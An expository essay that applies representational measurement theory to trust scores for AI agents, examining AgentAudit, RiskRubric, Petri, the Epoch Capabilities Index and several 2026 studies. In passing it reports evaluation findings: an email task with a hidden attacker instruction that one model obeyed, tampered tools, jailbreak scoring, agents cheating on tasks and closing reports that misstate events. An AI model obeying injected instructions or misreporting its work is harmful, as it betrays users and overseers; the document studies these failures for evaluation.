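# Can the trustworthiness of AI agents be measured as a quantity?

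## What makes a number a measurement of a quantity?

A trust score for an AI agent is a number, often out of 100, meant to summarize how far people can rely on the agent. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings, for example by searching files, running code, sending messages or placing orders. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing agents, grades an agent on ten components, including planning, memory and security, and adds the weighted grades to produce a trust score between 0 and 100.

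We can use the representational theory of measurement to judge whether such a figure measures anything. Psychologists, philosophers and mathematicians developed this mathematical theory in the twentieth century. It sets out what must be true of things before numbers can represent how much of a quantity they have.

If agent A has a score of 80 and agent B has a score of 40, A's score is twice B's, but it is much less clear that A is twice as trustworthy. Arithmetic relations between numbers need not hold between the things they label. For example, the house at number 80 is not twice the house at number 40. One rod is twice as long as another if two copies of the shorter rod, laid end to end, reach exactly as far as the longer one. For A to be twice as trustworthy as B, there would have to be a comparable fact about agents.

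### Trust and merited reliance

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is an attitude that one party has towards another, and trustworthiness is a property of the other party. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review that draws on several disciplines, finds that philosophers and psychologists agree on this distinction. A questionnaire in which programmers rate their confidence in an agent therefore collects data about the programmers. The agent's trustworthiness is the degree to which it merits reliance for a given task. People may rely heavily on an agent that writes fluent nonsense, or stop using a trustworthy one after a brief run of errors. The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose target is in fact trustworthy. A person can therefore have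 strong evidence that someone is trustworthy and still be let down.

The words "for a given task" matter because trust, as described by the political theorist Russell Hardin, whom the entry cites, is a three-place relation in which one party trusts another to do something in particular. For agents, this means that someone relies on an agent for a task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* record an objection from the philosopher Karen Jones, who thinks this analysis misses a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines. Her objection has little force here because people normally turn to an agent for a particular task.

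How far an agent can be trusted also depends on who is relying on it. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) treats trust as a judgement that depends on context and distinguishes three cases: a developer uses an agent's code, another agent takes that code as its input, or a whole organisation depends on what the agent puts into its shared repository. The developer can inspect the code and reject it. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, two multi-agent systems that the paper discusses, each agent passes work to the next with limited checks on its meaning. If an agent makes an obvious error once a day, it might be reasonable for the developer to rely on it a good deal and for the next agent to rely on it very little. A score of 80 on its own doesn't specify the task or who is relying on the agent.

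Some philosophers doubt that the word "trust" applies to machines. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what. Annette Baier argued that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed. A broken alarm clock disappoints its owner, whereas a friend who fails to turn up may have betrayed them. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports the view that trust in artefacts is a category mistake for this sort of reason. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp disagree. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they argue that artefacts have obligations of a kind, which come from their functions. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses their account but doubts that a tool can have commitments or obligations that would ground trustworthiness.

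Merited reliance is a less demanding notion than either side of that dispute has in mind. It is close to what Jones calls "risk-assessment views", on which a party is trustworthy if it will do what others count on it to do, whatever its motive. Critics object that such views erase the distinction between trust and reliance, but that seems acceptable for someone deciding whether to let an agent handle the company's accounts. It also makes measurement easier, since a score of merited reliance need not measure the agent's goodwill.

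### From observations to numbers

Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, start from what they call an empirical structure, which is a set of things together with the observable relations between them. It leaves out nearly everything else about the experiment. For example, if someone weighs four stones in pairs on an equal-arm balance, the empirical structure consists of the stones and the results of the weighings. The notation a ≿ b means that stone a is at least as heavy as stone b, so the pan holding b does not sink.

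For the stones to have an order of weight at all, ≿ must be a weak order, which takes two properties:

- **Transitivity:** if a ≿ b and b ≿ c, then a ≿ c.
- **Completeness** (Luce and Suppes write "connected"): for any a and b, either a ≿ b or b ≿ a, or both.

If both a ≿ b and b ≿ a hold, the stones balance, and we write a ∼ b. If only a ≿ b holds, a is heavier, and we write a ≻ b.

The next step is to find a representation, an assignment of numbers that mirrors the observed relations. Here that means a function f, giving each stone a number, such that

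f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a ≿ b.

Mathematicians call this mapping a homomorphism. It gives two stones the same number when they balance. For a finite weak order, one way to construct it is to assign each stone the number of stones that are no heavier than it, including itself. If p is heaviest, q and r balance, and s is lightest, then p gets 4, q and r each get 3, and s gets 1, and the numbers match the result of every weighing.

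The recipe fails if either property fails. If p outweighed q, q outweighed r and r outweighed p, the numbers would have to satisfy f(p) > f(q) > f(r) > f(p), which is impossible. If the balance gave no result for some pair, one of the two numbers assigned to that pair would still be larger, or they would be equal, so the assignment would include a comparison that nobody had observed.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, divide the theory's work into two problems. The representation problem is to show that an empirical structure has the same form as some suitable structure of numbers. The uniqueness problem is to find out how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers. Suppes and Zinnes note that some numerical relations will always match any finite set of things, so a match is of little interest by itself. A suitable structure has to use familiar relations such as "greater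 than" or "plus". Eddon, in *Quantitative Properties*, gives the example of numbering sneakers 1 and dress shoes 2, which captures nothing interesting about shoes. On Eddon's account, quantities are distinctive because they have distances as well as an order. It is a fact about the objects, for example, that a two-gram object is closer in mass to a one-gram object than to a twenty-gram one.

Real instruments satisfy the axioms only roughly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that equality between numbers is transitive, but physical comparison reveals only approximate equality, which is not transitive. On a coarse balance, object *a* may balance *b* and *b* may balance *c*, even though *a* visibly outweighs *c*. So when real data violate an axiom, researchers have to work out whether the cause is the objects or the instrument.

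### Scale types

The numbers 4, 3, 3 and 1 represent the four stones as well as 100, 7, 7 and 2 do, because the weighings established only their order by weight. A permissible transformation changes the numbers but preserves everything they represent, and the set of permissible transformations determines the type of scale. The standard classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) lists the ordinal, interval and ratio types. Later work added the absolute type.

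| Scale type | Permissible transformations | Physical example | What the numbers carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any order-preserving function | Mohs hardness of minerals, 1 to 10 | Order |
| Interval | ax + b, with a positive | Temperature in degrees Celsius | Order and ratios of differences |
| Ratio | ax, with a positive | Length in metres | All of that, and ratios |
| Absolute | None | The number of people in a room | Everything, including the number itself |

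Stevens also listed a nominal scale, in which numbers serve only as names, like those on football shirts. Luce and Suppes remark that people do not generally count this as measurement, since it involves no ordering.

The differences are easier to see with a third agent, C, which scores 60, so that A, C and B score 80, 60 and 40. Squaring each score and dividing by 100 gives 64, 36 and 16. The order is the same, but the gaps, which were equal, are now 28 and 20, and A's score is four times B's instead of twice. If all that anyone has observed about the agents is their order, the new numbers are as good as the old, and the equal gaps and the "twice" came only from the choice of numbers. Halving the original scores and adding 50 gives 90, 80 and 70. The gaps are equal again, but A's score is only about 1.29 times B's. On an interval scale, this change loses no information. Multiplying the original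 scores by 0.9 gives 72, 54 and 36. Of the three changes, only this one keeps A's score at twice B's.

All four sets of numbers stay between 0 and 100, and we can't tell just by looking at them which changes were harmless. That depends on what somebody has established about the agents. Stevens offered a practical check: if a scale still serves its purpose after someone adds a constant to every value, it is not a ratio scale, and if it still does after someone squares the values, it is not even an interval scale.

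A permissible transformation changes the description of a thing without changing the thing itself. Luce and Suppes illustrate this with a cube that measures 4 yards on each side. Converting the unit to feet changes the 4 to 12 but leaves the cube the same, whereas enlarging each side to 12 yards produces a different cube. Both operations multiply the number by three, and Luce and Suppes blame the confusion between them for much of the long dispute over which statistics suit which scales.

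Louis Narens and Theodore Alper showed that no type of scale falls between ordinal (order only) and interval (equal intervals) for structures that fill the whole line of real numbers and look alike from every point. Some types do fall between interval and ratio, but Luce and Suppes know of no use for them in science. Narens and Alper's result does not carry over to finite sets. Luce and Suppes observe that when a finite set of things has an ordering of differences, the full set of faithful numberings generally has no simple description. Any comparison of a dozen agents is finite, so the labels in the table are idealisations for agents in a way that they are not for length.

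### Meaningful statements

In measurement theory, a statement is meaningful if its truth does not change under any permissible transformation of the numbers in it. *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (Suppes, 1959) introduced the idea with two examples about the sun's mass. "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶" has no truth value without a unit, but the claim that the sun has at least ten times the earth's mass is true in every unit of mass.

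Three sentences about temperature and length show the test at work.

If it was 10 degrees Celsius yesterday and is 20 today, the claim that today is twice as hot as yesterday is true in Celsius. In Fahrenheit the temperatures are 50 and 68, a ratio of 1.36, so the claim is false. The claim is meaningless because its truth changes when Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32), which is a permissible transformation of an interval scale.

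The sentence "The temperature rose twice as much today, from 10 to 20 degrees, as it did yesterday, from 5 to 10" is meaningful because converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the ratio of the two rises. In Fahrenheit, the temperature rose 18 degrees today, from 50 to 68, and 9 degrees yesterday, from 41 to 50, so today's rise is still twice yesterday's. The same is true of any conversion from x to ax + b, with a positive, because b drops out of each difference and a cancels in the ratio.

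The sentence "This table, at 200 centimetres, is twice as long as that one, at 100" is also meaningful. In inches the lengths are 78.74 and 39.37, and the ratio is still 2. Converting between units of length doesn't add a constant b, because zero length is zero in every unit.

Temperature can support ratios once physics supplies a zero that is not arbitrary. On the Kelvin scale, today was 293.15 K and yesterday was 283.15 K, so today was about 1.04 times as hot. The "twice" in the Celsius sentence was therefore badly wrong as well as arbitrary, and nobody could have discovered that from Celsius readings alone.

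A meaningful statement can be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes the mathematician Fred Roberts's example, "I weigh more than the elephant in the zoo", which is meaningful because it is false on every acceptable scale of weight. A meaningless statement, in turn, is not gibberish. "The Celsius reading was twice yesterday's" is a true report about a thermometer, and "A's score is twice B's" is a true report about two scores. The problem arises when we infer from the scores that agent A is twice as trustworthy as agent B.

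The step can go wrong even when nobody mentions a ratio of trustworthiness. Suppes imagines a psychologist whose new test only ranks people by ability. The psychologist divides each person's score by their age and predicts that the person with the lower quotient will be less intelligent. If a seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old scores 7, the quotients are about 0.43 and 0.58, so the older child ranks higher. But because the test only ranks people, the lower score could just as well have been 6. The quotients would then be about 0.86 and 0.58, and the younger child would rank higher. A buyer who divides an ordinal trust score by an agent's price to find the best value has the same problem.

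### How length and weight get their ratios

The right to say "twice as long" comes from an operation. Rods can go end to end and weights can share a pan, and in each case the combination is itself a thing with a length or a weight. The general term is concatenation: an observable way of joining two things that numerical addition can represent. Write a ∘ b for a joined to b. Luce and Suppes list the conditions under which ordering and joining together yield a quantity, which measurement theorists call an extensive one:

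- **Order.** The relation ≿ is a weak order, as with the stones.
- **Commutativity:** a ∘ b ∼ b ∘ a. It makes no difference to the total length which rod comes first, or to the total weight which stone goes on the pan first.
- **Associativity:** (a ∘ b) ∘ c ∼ a ∘ (b ∘ c). Three rods reach equally far whichever two the experimenter joins first.
- **Monotonicity:** a ≿ b exactly when a ∘ c ≿ b ∘ c. Adding equal weights to both pans never changes which pan sinks.
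- **Positivity:** a ∘ a ≻ a. Two copies of a rod reach further than one.
- **Archimedean condition.** However short a is and however long b is, some finite number of copies of a, end to end, reach at least as far as b. No rod is infinitely long compared with another.
- **Solvability.** If a ≻ b, there is some c small enough that a ≻ b ∘ c. However slight the difference between two rods, a sliver exists that would not make it up.

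Given these conditions, a theorem guarantees a function f, with positive values, that satisfies both

f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a ≿ b, and f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b).

An experimenter can check four of the conditions, commutativity, associativity, monotonicity and positivity, with actual rods. The Archimedean condition cannot be tested directly, because if a thousand copies of a short rod laid end to end fall short of a longer one, another thousand might still reach it. Solvability depends on whether the collection contains enough different rods, so a box of only three will fail the condition even though length is a measurable quantity.

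Building a ruler shows how the numbers arise. We choose a rod as the unit and make exact copies of it. One copy has length 1, two copies end to end have length 2, and so on. Luce and Suppes call this a standard sequence, and the centimetre marks on a metre rule are an everyday example. If a table is longer than seven copies and shorter than eight, its length is between 7 and 8. Using rods one tenth as long, we might find that it is between 7.3 and 7.4. The Archimedean condition ensures that the count always ends. Solvability supplies ever smaller rods, so we can make the gap as small as we like.

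The only free choice was the rod u. Starting from a different rod multiplies all the numbers by a constant. Luce and Suppes give a short proof for the simplest case, a set of identical weights. Let f and f* be two additive representations, and let a be one of the weights. A pile of n weights has the value n·f(a) in one representation and n·f*(a) in the other. The n cancels, so the ratio between the two values is the same for every pile. The permissible transformations are therefore exactly multiplications by a positive constant, which makes the scale a ratio scale.

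"Rod a is twice as long as rod b" now means a ∼ b ∘ b. This statement contains no numbers, and anyone with three rods can check it. Eddon, quoting the theory's standard treatise, notes that even the use of addition is partly a convention. We could just as well assign rods of length 1, 2 and 3 the numbers 2, 4 and 8, and multiply instead of adding. Joining the two shorter rods would then give 2 × 4 = 8, the longest rod's number. A doubled rod would have the square of the original number, but two copies of b would still match a. A claim that agent A is twice as trustworthy as agent B needs an equally solid basis, either a way of joining agents that behaves like ∘ or another kind of observation that serves the same purpose.

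### Who counts as measuring

The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz posed the founding question of measurement theory in his 1887 essay "Counting and Measuring": under what conditions can numbers with units express relations between real objects? In 1901, the mathematician Otto Hölder stated the conditions on things as axioms and the adequacy of the numbers as a theorem. In the following decades, Norman Campbell, a physicist turned philosopher, argued that fundamental measurement requires an operation like joining rods end to end. In his view, other magnitudes could get numbers only through magnitudes that have such an operation, as density does from mass and volume.

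Psychology had no operation for adding sensations, and in 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee to consider whether sensations could be measured. Its 19 members debated for seven years without changing their minds, according to Stevens, whose loudness scale was their test case. One member held that a law relating the intensity of a sensation to that of its stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what adding sensations meant. Stevens replied with a much looser definition of measurement as the assignment of numerals to things according to rules. He thought the useful question was which kind of scale the rules produce.

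The representational theory combines the work of Helmholtz, Hölder and Campbell on axioms with Stevens's work on scale types. According to Diez, who traced the theory's history, the two came together in a 1951 paper by Suppes. The theory's standard statement is the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by David Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky. The book agrees with Campbell that numbers need a basis in observed relations. It rejects the claim that concatenation is the only possible basis, partly because Luce and John Tukey had found another in 1964, conjoint measurement, which works from the joint effect of two factors. Some critics of the theory think scale types make little difference to practical work with data.

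By Stevens's loose definition, *AgentAudit*'s weighted sum is already a measurement because it follows a consistent rule. By the stricter standard of Krantz and his colleagues, the rule is only a candidate for f, and someone still has to identify the relations between agents that f mirrors. The stricter standard is the right one for the claim about A and B. A consistent rule guarantees that the same test results always yield the same score, but this gives no reason to think that a score of 80 represents twice as much of anything as a score of 40.

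### Bringing the theory to AI

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes applying this apparatus to AI systems in general. Perrier complains that AI evaluation lacks common standards and that its practices can't be compared. The paper recommends combining the representational theory, probability theory, and the working methods of physical and psychological measurement. The basic construction starts with the set of AI systems and the relation "is at least as capable as", possibly relative to a set of tasks. The axioms that this relation satisfies then determine the kind of scale.

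Perrier also sorts some existing numbers by type. A leaderboard position is ordinal because it shows that one model is better than another but not by how much. Perrier's example of an interval scale is a hypothetical capability score from a statistical model of test results. Training time, energy use and parameter counts have true zeros, so their ratios make sense. All the secure ratio scales on the list therefore measure a system's size or the resources it uses. Perrier instead places trustworthiness among the deeper constructs that people must infer from behaviour.

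Perrier acknowledges obstacles to the proposal. One system may beat another on some tasks and lose on others, in which case there might be no single ranking from worse to better. Developers retrain systems, so what is being measured may change between measurements, and a score that is valid in one domain may not be valid in another. The paper is best read as a research programme, since Perrier proves no representation theorem for any attribute of an AI system and reports no test of the axioms.

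Some work that applies measurement theory to AI relies less heavily on axioms. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which examines how researchers compare the success rates of attacks on AI models, describes a spectrum from representational measurement to pragmatic measurement, in which a number is justified by its usefulness for some purpose. Physical units such as the metre and the kilogram lie near the representational end. A trust score could be a respectable pragmatic measurement, useful for deciding which agents need a closer look, without supporting the claim that one agent is twice as trustworthy as another.

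Perrier's most practical suggestion is that every claim of measurement should come with a declaration of four things: the empirical system, the numerical system, the function from one to the other, and the group of transformations that leave the information intact. For agents A and B, the empirical system would be a set of agents with a relation such as "merits at least as much reliance for this task, from this user", and an account of how anyone observes that relation. The numerical system would be the numbers from 0 to 100 with their usual order, and also addition if something about agents corresponds to it. The function would be the scoring rule, such as *AgentAudit*'s weighted sum. For "twice as trustworthy" to mean anything, the group would have to contain only multiplications by a positive constant.

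## What do trust scores for AI agents contain?

*AgentAudit*, a framework built under an internship programme of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, is a useful example because its full method for calculating a trust score is public. The framework evaluates an agent's execution trace, which records the user's request, the agent's plan, its tool calls and their results, and its final answer. Ten modules each grade one aspect of the trace from 0 to 100, and the weighted sum of these grades gives a single composite score.

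| Module | What it checks | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Whether the instructions the model acted on still match what the user asked | 0.15 |
| Tool correctness | Whether the tools returned the true answer | 0.15 |
| Planner | Whether the plan was logical and efficient | 0.10 |
| Tool selection | Whether the agent called the right tools | 0.10 |
| Tool invocation | Whether it gave them the right inputs | 0.10 |
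| Alignment | Whether its reasoning about a harmful request holds up | 0.10 |
| Memory | Whether it recalled the right facts | 0.08 |
| Tool faithfulness | Whether its final answer matches what the tools returned | 0.08 |
| Security | Whether it withstood six kinds of attack | 0.08 |
| Execution integrity | Whether the run followed the expected pattern | 0.06 |

Each module's scale has four tiers: near-failure, significant deviation, minor deviation and optimal. Some checks are mechanical, such as whether a tool returned the right price. For checks that depend on meaning, *AgentAudit* uses a judge model, a language model that grades the output of other models. The judge compares the trace with written criteria for the tiers and returns a score and a confidence value. The confidence value does not affect the composite. The criteria separate a minor deviation from a significant one, but the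 judge sets the exact score within a tier.

The designers gave instruction integrity and tool correctness the largest weights because a failure in either spoils every later stage. As a result, if an attacker tampers with a flight-search tool so that it returns ₹8,000 for a ₹5,000 flight, an agent that faithfully reports ₹8,000 loses points for tool correctness, even though the fault lies in the tool. This makes more sense if the score describes the whole system someone would rely on than if it describes the agent.

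The security score is a weighted sum over the six kinds of attack. Jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's safety training, make up 20% of the security score and so 1.6% of the composite (0.2 × 0.08). An agent with perfect scores on everything else would lose only 1.6 points if its resistance to jailbreaks fell from 100 to 0.

The designers capped the composite so that good scores can't hide a severe failure. If an agent scores 29.9 or below on security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity, its composite can't exceed 30. An agent that scores 95 on nine modules and 30 on security has a composite of 0.92 × 95 + 0.08 × 30 = 89.8. If its security score drops to 29.9, its composite drops by almost 60 points, to 30. The cap doesn't cover alignment, so an agent that scores 0 on alignment and 95 on everything else still gets 85.5.

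### The test of five models

The designers ran five language models as agents on nine tasks in simulated settings such as banking, email and trip planning. Two tasks were ordinary work, and the other seven each contained an attack or another trap. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest mean composite score (95.1), followed by GPT-5 (80.6), Sarvam 105B (57.6), Llama 3.3 70B (45.7) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (22.6).

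Nearly all of the gap between the top two models comes from the cap, whose value the designers chose. GPT-5 scored exactly 30 on the email and jailbreak tasks. On the other seven tasks it averaged 95.0, against 95.6 for Claude Sonnet 5. If the cap had been 50, and GPT-5's uncapped scores on those two tasks were at least that high, its overall mean would have been 85.0.

*AgentAudit* also labels how each agent behaved, and the labels sometimes conflict with the scores. In the email task, an attacker hides an instruction in a message. Claude Sonnet 5's run scored 91 but got the label "unsafe compliance", meaning that the agent understood a malicious instruction and carried it out. GPT-5's run scored 30 and got the label "safe by incompetence". Anyone choosing an agent by its score on this task would pick the one that, according to its label, obeyed the attacker. A separate module assigns the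 labels, and it has no weight in the composite score.

The designers list several caveats. The weights are defaults that "remain to be calibrated empirically". Claude Sonnet 5 judged all 45 runs, including its own, and scored highest. Each model tried each task only once, so a lucky or unlucky run could move a score. Gemini 2.5 Flash stood in for a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and mostly failed because it misused the tools, so the designers don't consider its results comparable with the others.

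The tiers alone require only an ordinal scale. The weighted sum requires more because it lets points on one module make up for points on another, so one point of instruction integrity offsets about 1.9 points of security. This assumes that each module has at least an interval scale and that the sizes of the ten modules' units are in fixed proportion to one another. Averaging the composite scores over nine tasks and describing the gaps between models in points also assume that the composite has an interval scale.

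### Other recipes for a composite

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes RiskRubric, which rates AI models with a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) announces its extension to agents and new weights for its six components. The weight of security falls from 25% to 20%. Vendor reputation, which had a weight of 5%, is replaced by "excessive agency", which measures whether a system stays within its assigned scope and has a weight of 16%. A model's score can therefore change when the new weights take effect, even if the model stays the same. RiskRubric's arithmetic requires the components to meet the same conditions as *AgentAudit*'s does.

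Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, proposes a trust score between 0 and 1 that agents would carry with their identity documents, modeled on human credit scores. The proposal is one person's draft, and no standards body has adopted it. A score of 0 means no trust, 0.5 is neutral and suits a new agent with no history, and 1 means maximum trust. Whoever uses the score decides what the values in between mean, and two issuers may legitimately give the same agent different scores. Hood advises against a plain average of the components, because a strong component could then make up for a weak one. For example, if nobody can establish where an agent came from, that should lower the whole score even if the other components are strong.

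Hood expects users to compare the score with a threshold, for instance by sending an agent's requests to a human if the agent scores below 0.7. This use requires only an ordinal scale. If all the scores and the threshold were squared, 0.8 would become 0.64 and 0.7 would become 0.49, and the same agents would pass.

Scores can also be multiplied. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) multiplies the compliance scores of two agents in a chain, where the final result depends on both (0.913 × 0.906 = 0.827). The agents in this toy example are two simple statistical models that predict credit risk. The product is lower than either score, whereas an average would fall between them, and if one agent scored zero, the whole chain would too. Comparing such products assumes that the scores are on a ratio scale, because adding a constant to every agent's score can change which chain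 scores higher.

### Four kinds of number

Composite scores are built from simpler numbers, which people also publish separately. These numbers fall into four kinds, based on what is observed and how they are calculated from it.

| Kind of number | What somebody observes | Usual arithmetic | Scale type the arithmetic presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge rating | A judge's opinion of a transcript | Averaging over transcripts | Interval |
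| Letter grade turned into points | An expert's choice among ordered grades | Averaging over experts and topics | Interval |
| Pass rate | Success or failure on each test | Counting, then dividing by the number of tests | Absolute |
| Latent-trait position | Many systems' results on many tests | Fitting a curve, then comparing differences | Interval |

**Judge ratings.** Anthropic released Petri, a set of tools for testing how AI models behave, in October 2025, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its current version is Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a collaboration with a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. An auditor model invents a situation and interacts with the model under test, and a judge model then scores the transcript. In Anthropic's diagram of the process, the judge rates each transcript from 0.0 to 1.0 for concerning behaviour, sycophancy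 (telling users what they want to hear) and deception. Picking out the most deceptive transcripts for a person to read uses only the order of the ratings, but comparing two models by their average ratings also uses the distances between ratings, because averaging counts a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 the same as one from 0.7 to 0.9.

**Letter grades.** The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies, rather than agents, in six areas such as risk assessment and governance. Seven experts read the evidence and choose letters, although not every expert grades every area. The 37 indicators have no fixed weights, so each expert decides what matters most within an area. The institute then converts the letters into points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them over experts and then over areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google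 DeepMind with 2.01, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

The experts give only letter grades, so the distances between grades come from the conversion to numbers, which makes the step from A− down to B+ slightly larger than the step from A down to A−. Averaging the numbers means treating those distances as real. The Future of Life Institute then turns the averages back into letters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both get a C.

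Some trust scores are pass rates. In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 AI systems through 100 invented scenarios in which an agent could search documents, query a database, read and write files, and send messages. Twenty-two scenarios tested safety, by which Qi and colleagues mean staying within the agent's permissions. In one, the agent is told that the legal department wants material sent to an outside auditor. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 0.682 for safety because it avoided a violation in 15 of the 22 scenarios. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did so in 12 and scored 0.545.

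As a share of those 22 scenarios, 0.682 is on an absolute scale, since there is no unit or zero to choose. Using it to say how much safer one agent is than another assumes that safety is proportional to the share. The answer also depends on whether we count successes or failures. GLM-5 had 1.25 times as many successes as Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.7 times as many failures. A failure rate, such as the rate at which an agent cheats on tasks, is one minus the corresponding pass rate.

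**Latent-trait positions.** A latent-trait model is a statistical model that explains test results by each system's position on an unobserved scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes one for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which concerns what models can do rather than how far they merit reliance. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark (a standard set of tests) with difficulty D is

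1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α says how sharply the benchmark separates models near its difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, D is 145.4 and α is 0.21, so a model with an index of 150 should score about 72%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the results.

The formula uses only the difference C − D, so the results don't determine where zero is. They don't determine the size of a unit either, because doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets both by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had chosen 0 and 100, a model now at 140 would be at 50. Comparing differences on the index therefore assumes an interval scale, and a ratio such as "15% more capable" has no meaning, just as it wouldn't for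 temperatures in Celsius.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the same kind of statistical model to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The benchmarks test replies to single prompts, so the results are about chat models rather than agents. A single trait explained 47% of the variation between models. Three traits explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Models' scores on two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests correlated at about −0.7 with their scores on one that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that no single safety ability can summarise the eight benchmarks. They instead give each model several scores and treat each score as if it were on its own interval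 scale.

### Profiles and checks in place of one number

Qi and colleagues reject the single number on principle. They define an agent's trustworthiness by five properties:

- **Reliability:** it completes legitimate tasks correctly, without refusing them needlessly.
- **Robustness:** it keeps to its purpose when it meets hostile or faulty inputs.
- **Safety:** it stays within its permissions.
- **Social-ethical alignment:** it behaves fairly and resists manipulation.
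- **Operational integrity:** it copes with tool failures and limited resources.

Each agent gets a profile of five pass rates. The paper argues that two agents with the same total may have profiles that nobody can rank without knowing the job. It therefore compares agents one property at a time and checks for dominance. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. GLM-5 dominates Mistral-Large-2 but not Llama-3.1-8B, which did better on robustness (20 of 20 scenarios, against GLM-5's 18) and worse on safety and social-ethical alignment. A dominance check requires only an ordinal scale for each property, because it never compares a gain on one property with a loss on another.

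When a user's priorities are known, however, Qi and colleagues allow a single score, a weighted sum of the five rates. This sum requires the same of the scales as *AgentAudit*'s does. With equal weights, GLM-5 scores 0.88 and Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.83. With a weight of 0.8 on robustness and 0.05 on each of the other four properties, Llama-3.1-8B leads by 0.96 to 0.90.

The other number, which Qi and colleagues report for all 13 systems, is risk-weighted failure. Each scenario has a severity from 1 to 5, and risk-weighted failure is the total severity of the scenarios an agent failed divided by the total severity of all scenarios. In a pilot with 24 scenarios, Qwen3-8B failed four, with severities adding up to 17 out of 81, which gives 0.21. After the researchers marked tool output as untrusted and blocked high-risk actions that nobody had confirmed, it failed only one, with a severity of 5,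 which gives 0.06. Adding severities assumes they are on a ratio scale, so that one failure of severity 5 is as bad as five failures of severity 1. The scenarios were synthetic, with only 14 to 26 for each property, and the researchers present the exercise as a trial of the method rather than an assessment of particular models.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) leaves an agent's existing benchmark score unchanged and reports the results of four checks beside it: whether the benchmark's own grading code reproduces the result, whether the answer came from traceable work, whether the agent's closing report matches what happened, and whether the result stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs. The paper calls this "a gate, not a score" because a recorded pass counts as trusted only if it clears all four checks, and a strong result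 on one can't make up for failing another. This requires no interval or ratio scale, since each check has a yes-or-no result.

Most recorded passes failed at least one of the four checks. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) cleared them all. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a computer's command line and are graded by automatic tests, 76 of 180 (42.2%) did. The most common problem on Terminal-Bench was instability, with 68 passes changing band over the five runs, while on Agents' Last Exam more passes failed because the grading code did not confirm them or because the work was untraceable. An average of the four checks would not have shown this difference.

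Two of the checks rely partly on a judge model, but most of the rejections don't depend on it. On Agents' Last Exam, the other two checks alone cut the 84 passes to 34. The stability check is less reliable. When Sediqin and colleagues ran two separate rounds of repeats with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the same settings, 25.3% of tasks changed band in one round and 46.0% in the other, although the tasks in the smaller round were a random selection from the larger. They also warn that there are too few passes to rank the agents. Their verdicts are about recorded results, and a trust score based on an agent's share of trusted passes would still be a pass rate, with a stricter definition of a pass.

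## Can agents be ranked from less to more trustworthy?

A buyer who picks the agent with the highest trust score uses only the order of the scores. Even ranking agents this way requires the relation "merits at least as much reliance as", written ≿, to be a weak order. It must be complete (any two agents can be compared) and transitive (if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C). If it isn't, there is no point in asking whether differences or ratios between scores are meaningful.

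### Dominance, judgement and choice

People can compare the trustworthiness of agents in at least three ways, though they have no instrument for it like the balance that shows which of two stones is heavier.

Testers can put two agents through the same situations and count A as at least as trustworthy as B (A ≿ B) only if A does at least as well as B in every one. This relation is always transitive, because if A never does worse than B, and B never does worse than C, then A never does worse than C. It is rarely complete, because it leaves two agents unordered if each does better than the other in at least one situation. Qi and colleagues published pass rates for 13 systems on five properties. Applied to those rates, the relation orders only 30 of the 78 pairs. More thorough testing tends to leave even more pairs unordered, because an extra situation can rule out A ≿ B but cannot restore it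 once another situation has ruled it out.

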